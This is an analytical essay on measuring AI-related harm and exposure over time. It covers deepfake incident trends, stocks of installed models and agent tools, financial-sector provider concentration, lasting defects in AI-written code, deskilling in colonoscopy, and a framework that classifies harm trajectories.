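The data are 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database over the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025. To find when excess risk changed, Abraham and colleagues used PELT, an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages. A penalty for each additional stretch keeps it from splitting the series at every small fluctuation.

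With their preferred penalty, PELT finds three periods. Excess risk averages 0.05 standard deviations below its overall mean until June 2020, 0.83 below from then until February 2022, and 0.43 above for the 43 months from March 2022 to the end of the data. They conclude that deepfake risk rose to a lasting higher level, which they label endemic, about a year before the raw number of incidents rose sharply. The 0.43 expresses the size of the shift relative to the usual scatter of the series, so it does not mean that harm was 43 per cent higher.

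A lower penalty gives five stretches:

| Period | Months | Incidents a month | Excess risk, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 15 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 15 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 25 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 8 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

March 2022 is no longer a turning point. It now falls in the middle of a period with the same excess risk as the first years of the data, and the higher level begins in January 2023.

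The two sets of results also give an average for the ten months right after the supposed break, March to December 2022. It must be about +0.08, because all 43 months average +0.43 and the last 33 consist of 25 months averaging +0.69 and eight averaging +0.05. Abraham and colleagues count a period as elevated only above +0.14. The first ten months and the last eight therefore both average below this threshold, and the 25 months in between account for the whole result. The evidence for 2022 is also thin, since the fifteen months from October 2021 contain only ten or eleven incidents.

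They tested whether the result depends on the half-life by repeating the analysis with three values. All three runs show a change from a low level to a higher one:

| Half-life | Stretches | Start of the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | February 2022 |
| 12 months | 4 | February 2022 |
| 24 months | 4 | September 2021 |
| 24 months, main analysis | 3 | March 2022 |

The last two rows should agree, because both use a half-life of 24 months and the same penalty. They differ by six months and by one stretch, so something else must have changed between the runs. The results still support a rise at some point between late 2021 and early 2023, but they don't establish the month.

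The rise appears at every half-life, but this is also less reassuring than it seems, because the trend terms in the regression adjust to whatever index is used. If a different half-life makes the index grow faster but still smoothly, the fitted trend becomes flatter and the expected number of incidents hardly changes. The rise would probably also appear with an index of something irrelevant that had grown smoothly over the same years.

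The regression's setting for how widely the counts scatter raises a similar concern. A value of 0.5 fits the data best, but Abraham and colleagues chose 1.5 because lower values left the series too smooth for PELT to work with. They report the same rise at 0.5, which eases the concern somewhat. Still, the sharpness of a break is hard to trust when they chose the setting to keep breaks visible.

### Roop and FaceFusion came later

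Abraham and colleagues connect the break in March 2022 with the release of two easy face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools' repositories were created later. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Roop's creation date as 28 May 2023, nearly 15 months after the break, and FaceFusion's as 17 August 2023.

A repository can be newer than the software in it if the developer moved the code from somewhere else. That seems unlikely to make the explanation correct, because the appendix to the same work describes Roop as the tool behind a "viral explosion" in 2023. Even the later turning point, January 2023, comes before either tool. Both tools may well have contributed to the incidents of late 2023 and 2024, but they cannot have started the rise.

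Without an independent record of harm, one of the few ways to check a statistical break is to see whether it matches a known event. Because of the mistaken date, this check fails here, and the statistical result lacks that support.

### Safer tools or a larger denominator

The last eight months of the data have the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but their excess risk is close to average. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to growth in the index of tool availability. They say that incidents per unit of availability have returned to baseline, but leave open whether risk has fallen or the index has just grown faster than the number of incidents.

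The two possibilities are easy to confuse because the only visible figures are stars and incidents. Here is a hypothetical case in which stars double and incidents stay the same:

| | Stars | People making deepfakes | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 stars | Incidents per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2, if users double | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
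| Year 2, if only onlookers add stars | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The rate per star halves in both the second and third rows. In the second, each user causes half as much harm as before, perhaps because most new users make harmless jokes. In the third, a tool has become famous among programmers who never run it.

In the actual data, growth in the denominator cannot fully explain the rise in incidents. Incidents rose about 66-fold, from 0.2 a month in the first period to 13.2 in the last. The index runs from 10 to 100, so it cannot have grown more than tenfold. Incidents per unit of the index must therefore have been at least five times as high in 2025 as before mid-2020, even allowing for rounding.

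The excess risk looks average because the number of incidents predicted by the regression was already high by 2025. Part of that prediction comes from the index, part from the upward trend over time, and probably part from the number of searches. A harm that kept growing along the fitted curve would score near zero every month. Despite the index's problems, incidents divided by the index would have shown more directly than excess risk whether deepfake tools are becoming more harmful.

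### What a star counts

The deepfake index is imprecise because stars correspond only loosely to working copies of the software. Someone can star a project and never download it, or download it without an account and leave no star. A person who switches tools may star both and be counted twice.

Fork counts come somewhat closer to measuring copies. A fork is a duplicate of a repository under another user's account, and it usually survives if the original disappears. Roop had 29,760 stars and 6,742 forks when Ecosyste.ms last updated its record in May 2025. But people who only want to run a program don't need to fork it, so fork counts don't measure installations either.

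Abraham and colleagues write that the eight repositories have "millions of stars" between them. This is almost certainly too high, because even two million would require an average of 250,000 each, more than eight times Roop's total. The error doesn't affect the index, which uses the monthly figures and rescales them, but it makes the number of copies seem larger than it is.

The 24-month half-life is also an assumption. It combines how long a copy survives with how long it stays useful, which an analyst would ideally treat separately. Files on a hard disk can last for many years, but a face-swapping program may become less useful much sooner, because newer ones give better results or because it stops working with current hardware. If investigators recorded which tool made each deepfake and how old the tool was, researchers could estimate the half-life of a tool's usefulness. For example,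 if the tools that made half of all deepfakes in 2024 made a quarter of them in 2026, and the total had stayed the same, that would suggest a half-life of about two years.

### Downloads and derivative models

For open-weight models, the most obvious indicator is the number of downloads. Sites that distribute models can show downloads over the past month or since the model's release. The monthly figure is a flow, and the all-time figure is a running total that cannot fall when people delete their copies, so neither measures the stock of copies currently stored.

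The difference between total downloads and surviving copies becomes large over time. If a model gained 1,000 downloads a month for ten years, its all-time counter would show 120,000, however many copies remained. If every download had created one copy, about 34,000 would remain with a half-life of 24 months, and about 9,170 with a half-life of six months.

The number of times a model is downloaded can be higher or lower than the number of copies that exist. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, which could add thousands of downloads from a single company. An engineer can also download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, or pass it on by a route that the original site doesn't record. A download count is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of copies. It is more useful as a sign of where interest is growing.

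Derivative models are versions that people make by training an open-weight model further, for instance so that it writes in another language or stops refusing requests. A count of derivatives, unlike a count of copies, shows how many distinct versions exist. This is useful because if the developer finds a dangerous defect and removes the original, the derivatives stay online and may have the same defect. To trace it, a monitor would need to know which models descend from which. The count is a poor guide to how much harm to expect, because one derivative might have ten million users and another none.

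### Scans and agent tools

Internet scans come closer to measuring what is installed. Programs that serve AI models to other computers often wait for requests in a predictable way, so a researcher can send a harmless request to a very large number of internet addresses and record which ones answer as a model server would. A scan that takes a day gives roughly the number of servers reachable that day, which is a true stock.

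Many scans run for months, so their totals can include servers that were never online at the same time. Suppose that 10,000 servers are online at any time, and that each month a fifth of them disappear and are replaced by new ones. After a year, the scan will have found 34,000 different servers, although only 10,000 were online at once. Servers that change their address will raise the total further, because the scan will count them again. To measure the stock, researchers should report how many servers were online at the same time. The cumulative list is useful mainly for working out how fast servers come and go. In this example, servers would have a half-life of about three months.

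Scans miss every model that runs on a laptop or behind a company's firewall, and these may well be most installed models. They can also include decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. But scans do count servers that accept requests from anyone, so they are a suitable measure of the risk that other people will use a server without its owner's knowledge.

The inventory for AI agents is the tools that people publish for them. A tool is software that lets an agent do something, such as open a web page or run a command. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a study of 177,000 agent tools by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. By early 2026, half of the downloads were of tools designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

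The breakdown is more informative than the total. A tool that looks up the weather and one that controls a whole computer each count once, but a mistake with the second could do far more damage. As with deepfake software, the count also measures availability rather than use. Many of the 177,000 tools may have hardly any users, and a few popular ones may account for most of what agents do. Measuring use would require logs of agents' actions.

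Matias and Zhang argue that regulators should judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and deployment setting. They wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Their criteria would suit an inventory of installed systems. For example, counting the agents that can spend money without approval would probably be a better guide to unwanted purchases than counting all agents.

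An inventory can also go out of date while its total stays the same. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, noted that an agent's capabilities can change if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The same 50 agents at a bank may pose much more risk in June than in January if they have since been allowed to make payments.

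### Models after retirement

If a company archives the weights of a model it retires, the model moves from the stock of systems in service to the stock of stored copies. Each archived model adds to the second stock and stays there unless someone deletes the files, so k for stored copies is 1.

A simple total of archived models would therefore rise as long as companies keep releasing new ones, and it would not be very alarming by itself. A copy on an offline disk that three people can access poses little danger. For monitoring, it would be more useful to know who can restart a model, how long that would take, and whether its safeguards have been kept up. A company could record this for each model without publishing its weights. Restart time matters most for deciding whether to count a retired model as part of the installed base, which includes systems that are ready for use.

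No developer could keep such a record for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang point out that developers also can't easily observe incidents with these models, and want the other companies that deploy them to report incidents too.

An old model can still do whatever it could do before newer models surpassed it. Ignoring old copies makes sense for some harms, since an attacker will usually prefer the best model available, but other harms don't require the best model. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device, and that it could change its strategy along the way. If a model on somebody's disk is good enough for that today, it will still be good enough in five years,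 unless defences improve. A half-life based on how quickly people lose interest in a model would wrongly show this risk declining.

### Dependence on a few providers

The number of installed systems also does not show how they are connected. A hundred banks that use AI may rely on twenty different suppliers or mostly on one. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) addresses this by listing separate indicators for adoption and for dependence.

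Adoption indicators show how widely institutions use AI and for what. They include the share of institutions with AI, inventories of what they use it for, and rough substitutes such as patents, job advertisements and technology spending. The indicators of dependence are more specific:

| What they measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Reliance on outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties provide |
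| Criticality | Number of AI services whose failure would disrupt essential operations |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that rest on one provider |
| Substitutability | Cost of switching to another provider, and the time it takes |
| Importance of the institutions | Share of the sector's assets in firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI |

Most of these describe arrangements that exist at a given moment, so they are closer to a stock than to a flow. The FSB does not use those terms, and its two groups do not match them exactly. For example, the share of institutions with AI is also a snapshot.

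An example with 100 banks shows why the second group is necessary. If twenty providers each serve five banks, and each provider fails for one day a year, the banks lose 100 working days in total, with five banks affected at a time. If one provider serves 80 banks and four others serve five each, the total is the same. In both cases, adoption is 100 per cent and the average bank loses one day. But in the second case, 80 banks lose their AI on the same day, which could do far more damage to the financial system than 80 separate failures spread over the year. A harm rate per bank would not reveal this difference, because it averages the failures.

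The FSB cites surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority which suggest that British financial firms' dependence on outside AI providers has grown quickly. Third parties implemented 33 per cent of the firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most frequently named providers of AI models accounted for 44 per cent of all mentions of model providers, up from 18 per cent. Shares of mentions do not show how much each firm relied on its provider.

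Firms rated about 16 per cent of the third-party uses as highly material, meaning especially important to their business. Since 33 per cent of AI uses were third-party, about one AI use in twenty was both third-party and rated highly material. These ratings were the firms' own, and a firm may not discover how much it depends on a service until the service fails. The FSB considers criticality one of the hardest things to assess, and found little evidence that authorities examine in depth how easily firms could switch providers.

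The figures are also infrequent. Of the 28 authorities that answered an FSB questionnaire in early 2025, fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. A rise from 18 to 44 per cent between two surveys could have happened in a few months and gone unnoticed until the second. In August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that the sector's dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence in the whole system, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

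Stored copies can reduce this kind of risk. The FSB notes that institutions can keep open-weight models on their own machines, which makes them less dependent on any one provider. A bank with a tested copy of such a model could keep working through an outage that stopped its competitors. But the developer could not update or withdraw that copy, so the bank would have to find and fix any dangerous defect itself.

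## Measuring harm and risk that outlast use

Much of what AI use leaves behind is harder to see than a stored copy of a model. A programmer may stop using an AI coding assistant, but the code it wrote stays in use, along with any security holes. Abusive images can stay online after the person who made them has deleted the software. A doctor who has relied on AI for a year may miss more when it breaks down than they would have before they started using it.

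The stock equation from the first section applies to all three, but each needs its own measurements:

| What remains | What adds to it | What removes it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defects, such as insecure code in service | Faulty code that AI writes and a project accepts | Repair, or deletion of the code | Number of open defects and their age |
| Persistent material, such as abusive synthetic images | New images, and new copies of old ones | Takedowns | Number online and time to removal |
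| Slow change in people or institutions, such as lost skill | Work that people hand over to AI | Practice without AI | Repeated tests without AI |

A latent defect is only a risk until something triggers it, whereas an abusive image harms its victim for as long as people can find it.

### Defects in AI-written code

Code is the easiest of these to follow, because software projects keep a record of every change. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits, or saved sets of changes, that five AI assistants wrote or helped to write in 6,299 public projects. They checked the code before and after each commit using static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. They attributed an issue to the AI if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed.

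This gave 484,366 issues. About 89 per cent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but seldom break it. Another 6 per cent were errors that could make a program fail, and just under 5 per cent were security issues. Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 that they could follow, 22.7 per cent were still there:

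| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues | Still present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

The share of issues still present does not fall with age, even though developers have had longer to fix the older ones. No single half-life fits this pattern. If the newest issues were six weeks old on average, and issues kept disappearing at the same rate, only about two of the 21,421 oldest would be left. Developers probably fix many issues within days and never fix the rest, which would make k low for a new defect and close to 1 for an old one. The age groups may also come from different kinds of project. Either way, a monitor needs the age of open defects as well as their number, since an issue that has survived for nine months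 will probably survive a tenth month.

The true share of surviving issues is probably higher than 22.7 per cent. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their published accuracy figures imply that the software was wrong about 9 of the 54 issues it classed as gone and 6 of the 45 it classed as present. If the error rates were the same in the full data, about a third of the issues would survive. This correction is rough because the sample was small and contained about twice the usual proportion of surviving issues. About one in seven of the sampled issues was a false alarm.

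Liu and colleagues report that the number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026. This probably overstates how fast the stock grew. They checked survival only in the latest version, so their curve seems to be a running total of today's surviving issues by the date each first appeared. Such a total can't fall, and it leaves out issues that were open in June 2025, for example, but have since been fixed. The growth also reflects increased use. About half of the surviving issues were less than three months old, because AI commits had become much more common.

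AI commits also fixed existing issues. They fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), so they reduced the total even as AI-introduced smells accumulated. However, they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. By contrast, *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that AI contributes more to fixing vulnerabilities than to introducing them in every language it covers. Both results can be true if that paper compares AI's share of all fixes with its share of all new vulnerabilities. For example, if projects gain 1,000 vulnerabilities and fix 500, AI could account for 20 per cent of the new ones and 30 per cent of the fixes, which is 200 introduced and 150 fixed.

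### How human code compares

Liu and colleagues had no human baseline, since programmers often use AI without leaving a trace. Despite this problem, Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked and compared the lines that AI agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. By the end, 75.8 per cent of the agents' lines were unchanged, against 65.6 per cent of the human lines, but the agents' lines were newer on average. In a model that accounts for time, project and type of file, later commits changed agents' lines at 1.11 times the human rate, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45).

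Whether a line of code survives is a poor indicator of defects, because people improve good code and leave bad code alone. Bug fixes are more informative. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 per cent of the lines written by agents and 2.7 per cent of those written by humans. The rate of corrective changes of all kinds was 49 per cent higher for agents, though the interval was wide, from 5 to 112 per cent.

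Each fix removes a defect from the stock, so the 49 per cent higher fix rate could reflect either more bugs or faster repair. It could also reflect labelling, because Xia and Miller identified fixes mainly from the wording of commit messages. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that Claude Code's commits contain bug-fix keywords 1.32 times as often as human commits in the same projects. Agents also made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. If agents label edits as fixes more readily than humans do, agent-written code will appear to need more fixing.

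Other researchers have found the comparison sensitive to such choices. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that later commits changed agents' lines more slowly than human lines when each contribution counted equally, but not significantly so when each line counted equally. A few huge contributions explain the discrepancy. One supplied 41.6 per cent of the lines from the agent Devin. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, and the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. Language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other, and keyword rules did much worse.

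*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also offers evidence in the agents' favour. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. However, the previous commit did not necessarily cause the bug, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves.

The strongest evidence against the agents comes from Xia and Miller, who ran static analysis on agent and human code as it entered the project, so their results don't depend on commit messages. Per line, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as people, and 1.51 times as many severe ones, so they probably do add more defects per line. It is unknown whether those defects also last longer than human ones, because Liu and colleagues tracked defects only in AI code, and the other survival studies tracked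 lines of code rather than defects.

Xia and Miller also tested whether the stock of agent-written code predicts later corrections. In projects where agent-written code made up a share 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8 per cent higher. The increase was similar for commits by people alone, so the agents' labelling habits can't fully explain it. But the share of agent-written code and the rate of corrective commits could both have risen over the year for some other reason.

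A stock of defects might even feed itself. Agents read existing code before they write more, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether they copy insecure patterns as they go. If they do, the stock equation needs another term:

S(t) = (k + g) S(t−1) + a(t)

Here g is the number of new defects each old one produces per period. With 100 other new defects a month and k = 0.9, the stock settles at 1,000 if g is zero and at 2,000 if g is 0.05. At g = 0.1, copying cancels repair and the stock keeps growing. Fixing old defects would then be worth more than it seems, because each fix also prevents copies.

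### Images that stay online

For abusive synthetic images, the stock is the number online. If uploads and removals are steady, it equals daily uploads multiplied by the average number of days an image stays up. If 100 images are uploaded a day and stay up for an average of 20 days, about 2,000 are online at any time. Cutting the average to 10 days or the uploads to 50 a day would halve that number.

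The average time to removal is misleading if it covers only images that have been removed. Suppose 100 images appear on the same day, and websites take down 60 within two days, but the other 40 are still up a year later. The reported average would be under two days because it leaves out the 40 images still online. It would be better to report the share of images still online after a day, a month and a year.

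A monitor should treat an image as removed only when no known copy is left, because the victim is hardly better off if one website removes it and three copies remain elsewhere. If an image gets most of its views in the first few hours, cutting the average time online from 20 days to 10 may shrink the stock of images without preventing much harm. The number of views before removal would therefore be a useful second indicator.

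### Loss of skill

Deskilling means that people get worse at a task because AI does part of it for them. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

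The drop is large, but the study can't establish that AI caused it because there was no comparison group. The review notes that differences in patients or season between the two periods, or a longer trend, may have contributed. For example, if doctors tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a design better suited to finding a lasting loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The outcome was the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

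| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted work got worse.

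This would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian results don't rule out some lasting loss. The estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. AI didn't raise their detection rate, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first and would normally have improved, so they may have lost some skill even though their result was unchanged. Three of those seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial is reasonable evidence against a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors, but weak evidence about everyone else.

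A stronger test would add a comparison group that never uses AI, and would regularly test the other doctors without AI, both while they have it and afterwards. The tests during use matter even if skill returns within weeks, because a hospital can't wait weeks when its AI fails during a working day. Institutions could run similar drills; a bank, for example, could cut off access to its AI provider for an hour twice a year and record how much work it can still do.

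### Cumulative probability

The chance that something has gone wrong at least once also grows with use, but it is not a stock. Suppose that every use of a system has the same chance p of causing an accident, independently of all the others. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000:

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one accident | Chance on the next use |
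|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

With enough uses, an accident becomes almost certain even if the risk per use never rises. The 63 per cent is the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 uses, calculated before the first use. If all of them go well, the chance on the next use is still 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an accident in the next 10,000 uses is 63 per cent again. In practice, nobody knows the chance per use exactly, so a long safe record is a reason to lower the estimate. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, only about one operator in twenty would get through 30,000 uses without an accident.

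If defects do accumulate, p itself rises. If p is 1 in 10,000 for the first 10,000 uses, 2 in 10,000 for the next 10,000 and 3 in 10,000 for the 10,000 after that, the chance of at least one accident in each successive block is 63, 86 and 95 per cent, instead of 63 per cent every time. So a monitor can look for accumulation by comparing accident rates over equal amounts of use. Accumulated defects can also cause harm after use stops. Insecure code, for example, can still let in an attacker years later, whereas with a constant p and no stock of defects, the risk ends with the last use.

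This matters to anyone who sets a budget for cumulative risk, because accumulated defects can keep consuming that budget after use ends.

### What incident records miss

Incident databases record events, but gradual harm often occurs without a distinct one. A security hole enters the record only if someone exploits it and someone else reports the attack. When a doctor misses a polyp because of lost skill, the colonoscopy appears normal, so there is no apparent incident to report.

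The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database across 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale rates individual incidents and therefore doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. *Harm Taxonomy* also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that the model misclassifies some incidents.

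Adding up the ratings would not solve this. Ten thousand small harms would appear as ten thousand "negligible" ratings, and the tracker gives the same rating to incidents with no reported harm of that type. More complete reporting would help with security holes, but not with harms that have no identifiable incident.

*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes watching for patterns across many interactions, such as sudden jumps in output or the same text structure turning up in unrelated work, but presents no data. Its framework avoids following individuals from one session to the next, which protects privacy but makes it hard to tell whether the same people are becoming more dependent or new people are arriving.

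### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of gradual harm to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have absorbed leads to irreversible collapse.

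Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, attackers can reach power grids through insecure household devices, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The argument depends on these problems making one another worse. For example, a government may struggle to organise a response to a blackout if nobody believes its announcements. If the argument is right, work on misinformation or surveillance also reduces existential risk, although researchers usually treat such harms and existential risk as separate subjects.

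The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for other work to determine and gives no time scale. A quiet decade could mean that society hasn't reached the threshold yet, and an improving one could be a temporary recovery, which the hypothesis allows. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, but scientists can measure those in tonnes and estimate how long they stay in the air. Deepfakes and lost jobs have no common unit, and nobody knows how quickly societies repair the damage from either. If they repair it quickly enough, the stock of damage from a steady stream of disruptions levels off, as in the first section, and never reaches a threshold.

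The decisive hypothesis is also hard to test before the event. The accumulative hypothesis is easier to test in advance because it predicts that society should be getting worse at absorbing shocks in the meantime, which researchers could observe. A suitable indicator would be the time it takes to recover from shocks of similar size. For example, researchers could record how long payments take to return to normal after an outage that hits a tenth of a country's banks, or how long depositors keep moving their money in response to a false report of a bank failure after the bank has denied it.

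Researchers would have to choose the shocks and the period in advance for this to be a real test. If recovery times stayed flat or fell over ten years while AI-related disruptions multiplied, the hypothesis would lose much of its support. If recovery times lengthened, AI would be only one possible cause, so researchers would also need to check whether recovery slowed most in the countries and industries that adopted AI fastest.

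## Telling a rise in use from a rise in danger

To tell whether an AI product has become more dangerous or only more popular, an analyst has to check whether harm grew faster than exposure over the same period. Mengesha and colleagues have turned this comparison into a procedure for public data. The analyst writes a precise question, estimates harm and exposure separately, and picks one of five labels.

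### Writing a question that a number can answer

A question like "are chatbots dangerous?" has no denominator. Mengesha and colleagues want every question to name a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, which they shorten to SORT. Their main example looks like this:

| Part | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
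| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | A calendar year |

The subject and the opportunity together define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator. The risk event here is a bad response, not an injury or a death, so a million events does not mean a million people were hurt. A chatbot response that urges somebody to die also counts the same as one that changes the subject.

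Narrow questions are more informative, but they leave less data. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is a death by suicide, most of the relevant database entries will match only in part, because the person was an adult or survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question is too narrow. But a broader question could hide a rise among teenagers, because most of the people counted would be adults.

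A language model searches the entries by reading each title and description, judging whether the subject and the risk event match, and estimating how many harms the entry covers. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether an entry fully matched the chatbot question, agreement between the model and the humans averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the humans. For a question about self-driving cars, the figures were 0.69 and 0.56. The model did worse at recognising the right kind of vehicle incident, with agreement of 0.51 compared with 0.80 among the humans. These results come from one run of one model, but they suggest that its matching is about as reliable as a person's.

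### Four grades of evidence

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in each period and grades both estimates:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine partial sources and proxies | Industry mileage, scaled up from one company's total |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error |
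| 4 | Abstain | Any quantity that experts cannot pin down to within a factor of 100 |

We can only be as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. For example, excellent crash reports do not help much if the mileage is a guess.

Abstaining is a proper result under this scheme, because people could otherwise mistake missing data for an absence of harm. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems and monitoring them after release, has a similar rule. If nobody monitors a route by which harm could occur, a lack of warnings from that route counts as "Unresolved" and never as evidence of safety. Mengesha and colleagues worry, however, that people will use the label "Unclassifiable" as an excuse to do nothing.

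Tier 2 seems too broad to be very informative, because two results with that grade can deserve quite different amounts of trust. It includes both self-driving mileage, which starts from a total that Waymo published, and estimates that depend on a long chain of assumptions.

### The trajectory grid

Two trends that can each go up or down give four combinations. Suppose that a system caused 100 harms in a million uses in the first year:

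| Label | Exposure | Harm per use | Possible second year | Harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Up | Up | 300 harms in 2 million uses | 150 |
| Mitigating | Up | Down | 150 harms in 2 million uses | 75 |
| Concentrating | Down | Up | 80 harms in 500,000 uses | 160 |
| Receding | Down | Down | 30 harms in 500,000 uses | 60 |

The fifth label, Unclassifiable, is for questions where the analyst can't establish one of the trends. Each label points to a different kind of response.

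The labels are easy to misread because they describe the rate and the exposure but not the total. In the table, total harm rises by half under "Mitigating" and falls by a fifth under "Concentrating". "Mitigating" is therefore an unfortunate name, although Mengesha and colleagues say plainly that harm can grow under a mitigating trend. They also say that a concentrating trend at a high level may be more urgent than an escalating one at a low level.

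The grid also has no accurate label for harm that grows in step with use. If exposure doubles and the rate stays the same, total harm doubles, but the case counts as Mitigating under the written definitions, even though nobody has mitigated anything. In the simulation that accompanies the grid, the same case comes out as Unclassifiable, even with perfect data. A sixth label would be more accurate for these cases, which may be common.

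The comparison also covers only two periods. If a harm surges in March and subsides by October, yearly figures may not show the surge.

### Chatbots and self-harm

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues compare 2024 with 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times | OpenAI's figures, extended by assumption |
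| Share with a harmful response | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% | An assumption that leans on OpenAI's figures |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up 67% | The two rows above, multiplied |

Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the label is Mitigating, while the number of harmful responses grew by two thirds.

The firmest of these inputs is a statement OpenAI published in 2025 about how many of its users have conversations of this kind. But the question covers every chatbot, only American users and a whole year. Getting from OpenAI's statement to 12 million conversations means assuming what share of the users are American and how much of the market ChatGPT has, and also assuming that people bring up suicide about as often with other chatbots. The 4 million for 2024 also needs an assumption about how common such conversations were before OpenAI published anything.

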